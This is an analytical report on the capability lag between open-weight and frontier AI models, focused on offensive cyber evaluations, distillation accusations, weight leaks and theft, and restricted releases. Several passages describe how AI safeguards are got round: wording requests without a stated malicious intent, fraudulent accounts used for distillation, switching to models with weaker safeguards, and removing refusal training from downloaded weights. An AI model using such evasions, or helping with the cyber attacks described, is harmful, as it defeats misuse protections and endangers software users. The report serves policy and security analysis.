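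*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks covering particular skills, such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. The second was a 32-step task on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap in cyber seems to have narrowed. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

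Lyptus Research tested cyber skills on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind in the length of task they could complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

| Measured by | What the tests cover | Models or period | Lag |
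|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task, using METR's data | Published September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Five releases, 2024 to 2026 | 64 to 175 days |
| CAISI | Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
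| CAISI | Several fields combined; cyber | GLM-5.2 | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks; simulated network | GLM-5.2 | 4 months; just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of cyber task | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Nearly all these lags fall between two and eight months, far less than the roughly two years that passed before anyone could download a model like GPT-3. But different groups can report similar average lags even when their indexes give very different lags for a single model. On the main Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind when Moonshot AI announced it. scaling01 points out that tests of short coding problems and office-style tasks make up 58 per cent of that index, and calculates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary ECI score. Raschka's figure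 is about three months.

The measured lag for Llama 3.1 405B varied even more between sources. It was 71 days in Raschka's series. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and that Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. A government worried about one dangerous skill needs a measurement of that skill, because general indexes can overstate or understate the lag in it.

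### From months to capability

A lag in months doesn't show how much less the follower can do. That depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *d* months, and an open-weight model is *L* months behind, then

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(*L* ÷ *d*).

Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The leader therefore handles tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower does at the closed models' rate, or 2.19 times as long at the open models' rate. The closed models' rate is the right one to use, because the lag measures how long ago closed models were at the open models' current level. But scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months for AI models in software engineering,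 which would make the ratio slightly more than 2.

Mozilla puts Opus 4.6's task length at about 12 hours. If the leader's task length is 1.74 times the follower's, a model 4.4 months behind could handle tasks of about 7 hours, a difference of 5 hours. If the leader reaches 120 hours and the lag is still 4.4 months, the follower reaches 69 hours and the difference grows to 51 hours. When ability grows exponentially, a constant lag therefore means a growing absolute gap, even though the ratio stays the same.

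It is unclear whether the lag will stay constant. If open models really doubled their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, open models would catch up in about 11 months. These figures are a weak basis for a forecast, because small errors in either doubling time change the answer a great deal. scaling01 extended trend lines on two indexes and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

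CAISI's results allow a different conversion, from scores to chances of success. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On the scale CAISI uses to report the results, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93 per cent. The formula assumes that one number sums up a model's ability, so it will be wrong for a model with unusual strengths.

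An attacker might make up for a lag by spending more. Lyptus Research estimates the lag at 5.7 months, which is also its estimate of how long task length has taken to double since 2024, so open models should manage cyber tasks about half as long as closed ones. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If an open-weight model benefited even two-thirds as much, the larger budget would more than offset the lag. The extra tokens may also be cheap. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the attack even with that many tokens, so a larger budget isn't always enough.

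### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can train a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at other work. The tests that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro made it look level with models about two months old, compared with CAISI's eight months. The difference is clearest on tests whose questions are private:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
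| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public mathematics problems) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Training aimed at the tests probably explains only part of this pattern. Public mathematics problems have also become so easy that they no longer separate the leading models, whatever their developers trained on. *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

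The same essay suggests why private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another host, and some hosts run models badly. CAISI dealt with this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

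Unreleased models are another reason to think the lag is longer. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes keep their strongest models private and that models without enough public results don't receive a score. Raschka gives a similar warning. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to keep them private because they aren't in the lead. A government relying on public scores would also start its control late if nobody outside the developer knew about a private model.

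Open-weight models are also weaker on long tasks than on short ones. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in the same general range as closed models from early 2026. But the model solved none of the challenges in a set that required attacks with several stages. It often completed the first stage and then failed to build on it.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never built an attack that let it run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These results came a week after commentators began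 to ask whether Kimi K3 had caught up.

### A danger level is passed once

A growing gap between leaders and followers is little reassurance if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, like the "Capability X" of Pilz and colleagues, because followers will reach that level however far ahead the leaders are by then. The leaders' progress could still help if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first.

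For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to fix the flaws they find with them before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Defenders get more time if the leading model's developer delays release and gives them early access, provided that rivals don't move faster.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting Anthropic's model had become pointless. The measurements suggest he was early. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21 per cent on the test using Chrome's flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, so someone with only open-weight models still lacked much of the restricted capability. His argument gets stronger each time a better open-weight model appears, and with lags of this size he may have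 been only months early.

An attacker may not need a reliable model either. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempts might alert someone, making later ones less likely to succeed. But an attacker can also try many companies once each, in which case a low success rate may be enough.

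A dangerous level of capability becomes easier to reach as the models that have it get smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance that leading models had a year or less earlier. Someone running such a model at home doesn't need a cloud provider, so neither the developer nor a host can refuse them access.

### Safeguards after a download

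A model can match an older closed model in capability and still be much easier to misuse. The Next Web article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, about an evaluation of GLM-5.2, puts that model only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but describes open-weight models as far behind in safety.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help in planning an attack, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software without any stated bad intention. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. GLM-5.2 therefore has some refusal training, but its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, and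 a competent attacker can leave out any mention of a malicious purpose.

Better refusal training would help only until someone with the weights removed it. A closed model's filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's or host's servers, so a person who downloads an open-weight model gets no such safeguards.

CAISI and AISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose filters they had arranged to switch off, because they wanted to measure each model's full ability. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so for someone whom the filters would stop, the best open-weight model may already be the most capable one available, even if it is six months behind the closed models.

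In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Security partners that Z.ai had vetted examined the model before the release, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai lost control over who used GLM-5.3 when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of security work, and can keep that requirement for as long as they offer the models.

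Browser developers often make a security fix visible in their public code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that the published model, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000.

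## Case reports: copying, leaks, theft and published methods

A developer that matches the leader within months may have trained on the answers of the leader's model, obtained the model's weights, read the leader's papers, hired its staff or done the work alone. The measured lags don't show which of these happened. A government needs to know, because withholding a model keeps rivals from copying its answers but has no effect on methods that are already public.

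| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A sample of the leader's answers | Access, a capable model of its own, further training | Detailed accusations, with counts from the accusers |
| Leaked or stolen weights | The whole model | Chips to run it | Undisputed leaks, but nobody can count undetected thefts |
| Published methods | Instructions | Its own training run | Public, and other groups have tried them |
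| Staff and documents | Unpublished know-how | Salaries and its own training run | A few court cases, otherwise mostly anecdote |

### How distillation works

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces

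loss = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*).

An API normally returns only the finished text, so the student is trained on just the token the teacher chose, *y*, and its loss is −ln *q*(*y*). Suppose that, when asked for another word for "large", the teacher would write "big" 60 per cent of the time, "huge" 30 per cent and "vast" 10 per cent. A student given the single answer "big" learns that this word is acceptable but nothing about the other two. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the original sense is therefore impossible through an API.

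Distillation now mostly means training one model, the student, on the written answers of another, the teacher. Developers usually discard answers that fail a check before training, and they can also use the teacher to generate exercises or grade the student's work.

The most valuable answers show the reasoning behind them. Leading developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now use more than half their computing for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A second model trained on the successful attempts avoids much of this trial and error. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6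 to 45.8 per cent. In DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after its own reinforcement learning, and 73 per cent after distillation from R1.

Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, training code or data, and it works poorly for skills the collected answers don't show. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had copied ChatGPT's style and remained much weaker on facts and on tasks the examples didn't cover. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, says the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much compute it has for training. DeepSeek's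 better results came from stronger starting models and a great many worked solutions.

The teacher's safeguards don't transfer reliably either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. If this is right, a developer cannot prevent the transfer just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions. The finding comes from Anthropic's internal research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

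### The accusations of 2026

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of using outside services to get round its restrictions on access. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes the letter.

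Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. In September, Anthropic published similar accusations against seven Chinese developers, with larger figures.

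| Developer accused | Period or date of report | Exchanges Anthropic claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
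| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The September report also names SenseTime and MiniMax without giving a count. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to collect the conversations.

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of the cost, but it is a poor measure of how much a student model learned, because some exchanges are short and some are useless for training. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, about the list price of Anthropic's Opus models, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million. The true cost was probably lower, since Anthropic says the resellers used stolen cards and credentials.

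The US government supported the companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies judged that distillation was core to these firms' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They also accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's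 *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Anthropic's account of Z.ai is the most relevant to whether controlling one developer can contain a capability. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both weaker. If the account is accurate, Fable's strict safeguards led Z.ai to copy other models instead, and Z.ai still released a model strong at finding and exploiting flaws.

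A restricted release seems to have worked better. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

### Replies and outside checks

The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was standard practice. Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. China later threatened "countermeasures" if the US used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation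 attacks* (2026).

Tian is right that distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop the open model Olmo 3. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The dispute is mainly about access and permission. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regard the conduct as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. The use of false identities and stolen cards is more serious, if the companies can prove it.

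Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders can't examine. It linked accounts to developers through network addresses, payment patterns and details that matched named employees. It also says that other companies saw the same actors on their services. This evidence is more specific than a general claim of copying, but these companies compete with the firms they accuse. The agencies' advisory does little to settle whether the accusations are accurate because it doesn't separate what the government found from what companies told it.

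The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model existed. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but both American models also appeared after mid-2025. A smaller discrepancy concerns Moonshot AI. The agencies accuse it of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic describes its September cases as campaigns against Opus models, with one unspecified exception.

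Some evidence comes from sources other than the accusers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* identifies Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distilling leading models, including work on avoiding detection. Many of their authors belong to military or state institutions, so the papers are weak evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek did. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that they were trained on text from those models, but such text is common on the web and a developer can collect it by accident.

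Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. If so, anyone who tested Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models through the companies' own services may have partly tested Claude, which could affect the measured lags. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights itself.

### How many months distillation is worth

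The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over Chinese developers by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capability, the institute calculated that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that distillation removes about half of that lead.

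The first step is sensitive to the rate of progress. If the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows *g*-fold each year, a 16-fold advantage is worth

lead in months = 12 × ln 16 ÷ ln *g*.

A lead of 13 months corresponds to *g* of about 13. The lead would be nearly 19 months if *g* were 6, and under 10 months if *g* were 30.

The estimate fits the observed gap of about seven months, but if distillation recovers 6.5 of the 13 months, almost nothing is left for published methods, staff who change employers, theft or Chinese developers' own inventions. ChinaTalk's author thinks such routes do help, and also adds two months to the observed gap because American companies keep their best models private for a time. A nine-month gap leaves only four of the 13 months for all the routes together, including distillation. So either distillation is worth less than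 6.5 months, or Chinese developers would be further behind without help than their compute suggests.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model an efficient start, but denies that they drive most Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it greatly. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that some Chinese laboratories abuse American APIs, but objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

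ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons: fear of the White House, and Zhang's belief that copying Claude could close the gap but would rarely lead to overtaking it. If ByteDance follows the ban and its models still keep pace with those of its Chinese rivals, distillation probably matters less than the agencies claim.

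American developers have also made copying harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and check for attempts to recover it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. The new measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways round them.

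Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer has to see the code and most of the commands it runs. A rival can check that code with ordinary tests, train on whatever passes, and then apply its own reinforcement learning. Customers' conversations can also reach a rival through resellers, one reason Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited reports that the new defences were causing DeepSeek trouble and suggested the gap could grow to nine months. Limits on Chinese access to chips tightened at about the same time, so it would be unclear which of the two had caused a wider gap.

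### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Training the largest version had taken about a million chip-hours, worth one or two million dollars at ordinary rental prices, while downloading it cost almost nothing.

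On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that runs LLaMA on a laptop. It stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, so the 7-billion-weight LLaMA needs about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, the recreation of ChatGPT that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example of distillation. They had trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. At the end of the month, another group released Vicuna. Training it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online cost roughly $300.

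The Stanford group had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, so Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, but the leak allowed people without permission to repeat the work. These projects combined Meta's weights, which provided the general ability, with OpenAI's answers, which taught the model to behave like an assistant. A control on either company alone would have left the other's contribution available.

The undisputed LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how well a determined developer can guard its weights, because Meta had already sent copies to many outsiders and in July 2023 published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. An older model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access was responsible. In both cases the weights leaked after the developer had shared them. A restricted release through an API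 avoids this particular risk.

### Protecting weights from theft

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five levels of security against deliberate theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
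| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One expert, weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, years, $1 billion |

If a model worries governments enough that they control its developer, it is an obvious target for the attackers in the bottom two rows. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level 5 is not yet possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 are meant to stop capable attackers outside governments, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. They include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte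 a second, copying 350 gigabytes, the size of GPT-3, would take about four days, which gives staff time to notice.

These are companies' descriptions of their own security, and outsiders can verify little of them. A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent thief would leave the original file in place and have good reason to keep quiet. A government that nationalised a developer could add guards and secure buildings, but it might also provoke more serious attempts at theft, a risk that Forethought raised about a merger.

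### Published recipes and the value of knowing that something works

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. It published graphs showing that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *How far behind are open models* finds that R1 passed a level of performance 4.3 months after o1's preview version did.

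DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, which is simple in outline. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, *r*, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training then uses

advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This method, with little added, raised an early version of the model from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million it had spent on the underlying model. A developer that wants to use the recipe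 therefore has to build or download a strong model first.

Before *Nature* published the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied to the journal's reviewers an accusation that it had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but said that text from OpenAI's models might have been among the web pages used to train the underlying model. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't rule out copying, but thought that other groups' success with the recipe showed it worked well enough without copying. This doesn't clear DeepSeek of what it allegedly did in 2026.

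Later open developers have published more. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's training data, code and intermediate versions along with its weights, so a newcomer can follow every stage of its development. Meta had earlier published a logbook showing how it managed a single OPT training run. Controls on a leading developer cannot withdraw this material.

Even an announcement that gives no method can help a rival. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and be worth $50 million if it worked. A developer that thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of success expects to lose $5 million. Once a competitor shows that the result is possible, the developer may raise its estimate to 80 per cent and expect to gain $30 million. It also knows which approaches to stop trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the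 first. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, whose results academic researchers came close to reproducing within seven months, well before the full replication, OpenFold, appeared.

A restricted release therefore gives rivals information. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it withheld the model but revealed to every rival that a model could be that good at finding software flaws. Keeping such a model secret would avoid this, but it would also keep the public and most defenders from preparing.

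The same effect makes copying hard to prove. The Allen Institute published a similar way of training on checkable answers in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek's R1, and Moonshot AI described its own version in the same week as R1. All three groups knew about o1 and were drawing on the same research, so their similar methods are not evidence that any of them stole from another.

### Staff and stolen documents

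Staff who leave take knowledge that papers omit, including which experiments failed. California, where many leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with very large pay offers, and Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left to lead ByteDance's AI research. Epoch AI expects talent to flow mainly towards the United States, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Movement between American companies is easier, and an order against one of them might prompt its researchers to leave for another where they could still train models.

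No one has measured how many months a developer gains by hiring a rival's staff, and courts can't easily separate a person's skill from an employer's secrets. In 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain confidential information, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because it described misconduct by former xAI employees but not by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to revise it.

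The clearest proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres while involved with two Chinese technology companies. The files contained designs for the machines that train models, and a recipient would still have had to build those machines. Ding began copying the files in May 2022, and Google did not discover what he had taken until around the end of 2023.

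## What happened when one developer or one model was held back

Customers don't need to copy or steal a restricted model if another company already sells one that is as good. In 2026, developers and the US government held back several of the strongest models, so it is possible to examine what rivals were selling in the meantime. Economists call such episodes natural experiments because outsiders can study the effects of a change that someone made for other reasons.

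These episodes are poor experiments because some overlap and several lasted only weeks. Training a large model takes months, so a rival that released a model during a short restriction had probably started, or even finished, training it before the restriction began. The release can show whether the capability stayed scarce, but not whether the restriction sped up or slowed down the rival's work.

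| Model or activity | Who restricted it | Period in 2026 | What else changed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From 7 April; still limited in October | Anthropic improved the model while few people could use it |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 12 to 30 June | A new executive order on AI; a stronger filter on Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | 26 June to 9 July | Fable 5 returned to the market |
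| Training runs and GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | August to autumn, in stages | Security failures at several developers |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November | Anthropic's stock market listing; tighter limits on chips for China |
| Claude as a military supplier | US Department of Defense | From February | The Commerce Department's order in June |

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

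Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected partners, for finding and repairing flaws in important software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated network attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

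GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, soon completed the network attack too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an early result of 2 in 10 attempts, and in May AISI reported 3 in 10. By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better and also solved Cooling Tower in 3 in 10 attempts.

| Model | When AISI reported it | Complete network attacks |
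|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | After its release in July | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

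AISI's shorter tasks gave similar results. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch. But AISI had reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview in April. The two scores for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the models, so it seems safest to treat the models as about equal on these tasks.

If Anthropic would otherwise have put Mythos Preview on general sale on 7 April, the limited release delayed public access to that level of skill, judged by the network attack, by about a month, until GPT-5.5 became available. OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because a month is too short to train such a model.

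Another test suggests a longer delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill in exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as many tokens. OpenAI published the claim 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the model became available to the general public 93 days after the announcement. If no other public model had matched Mythos Preview on this test before then, the limited release delayed public access to this level of skill by about three months.

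Both figures measure what the models can do, which may be more than customers can access. OpenAI applies safeguards to GPT-5.5 customers, so an attacker may not have been able to use every capability AISI measured.

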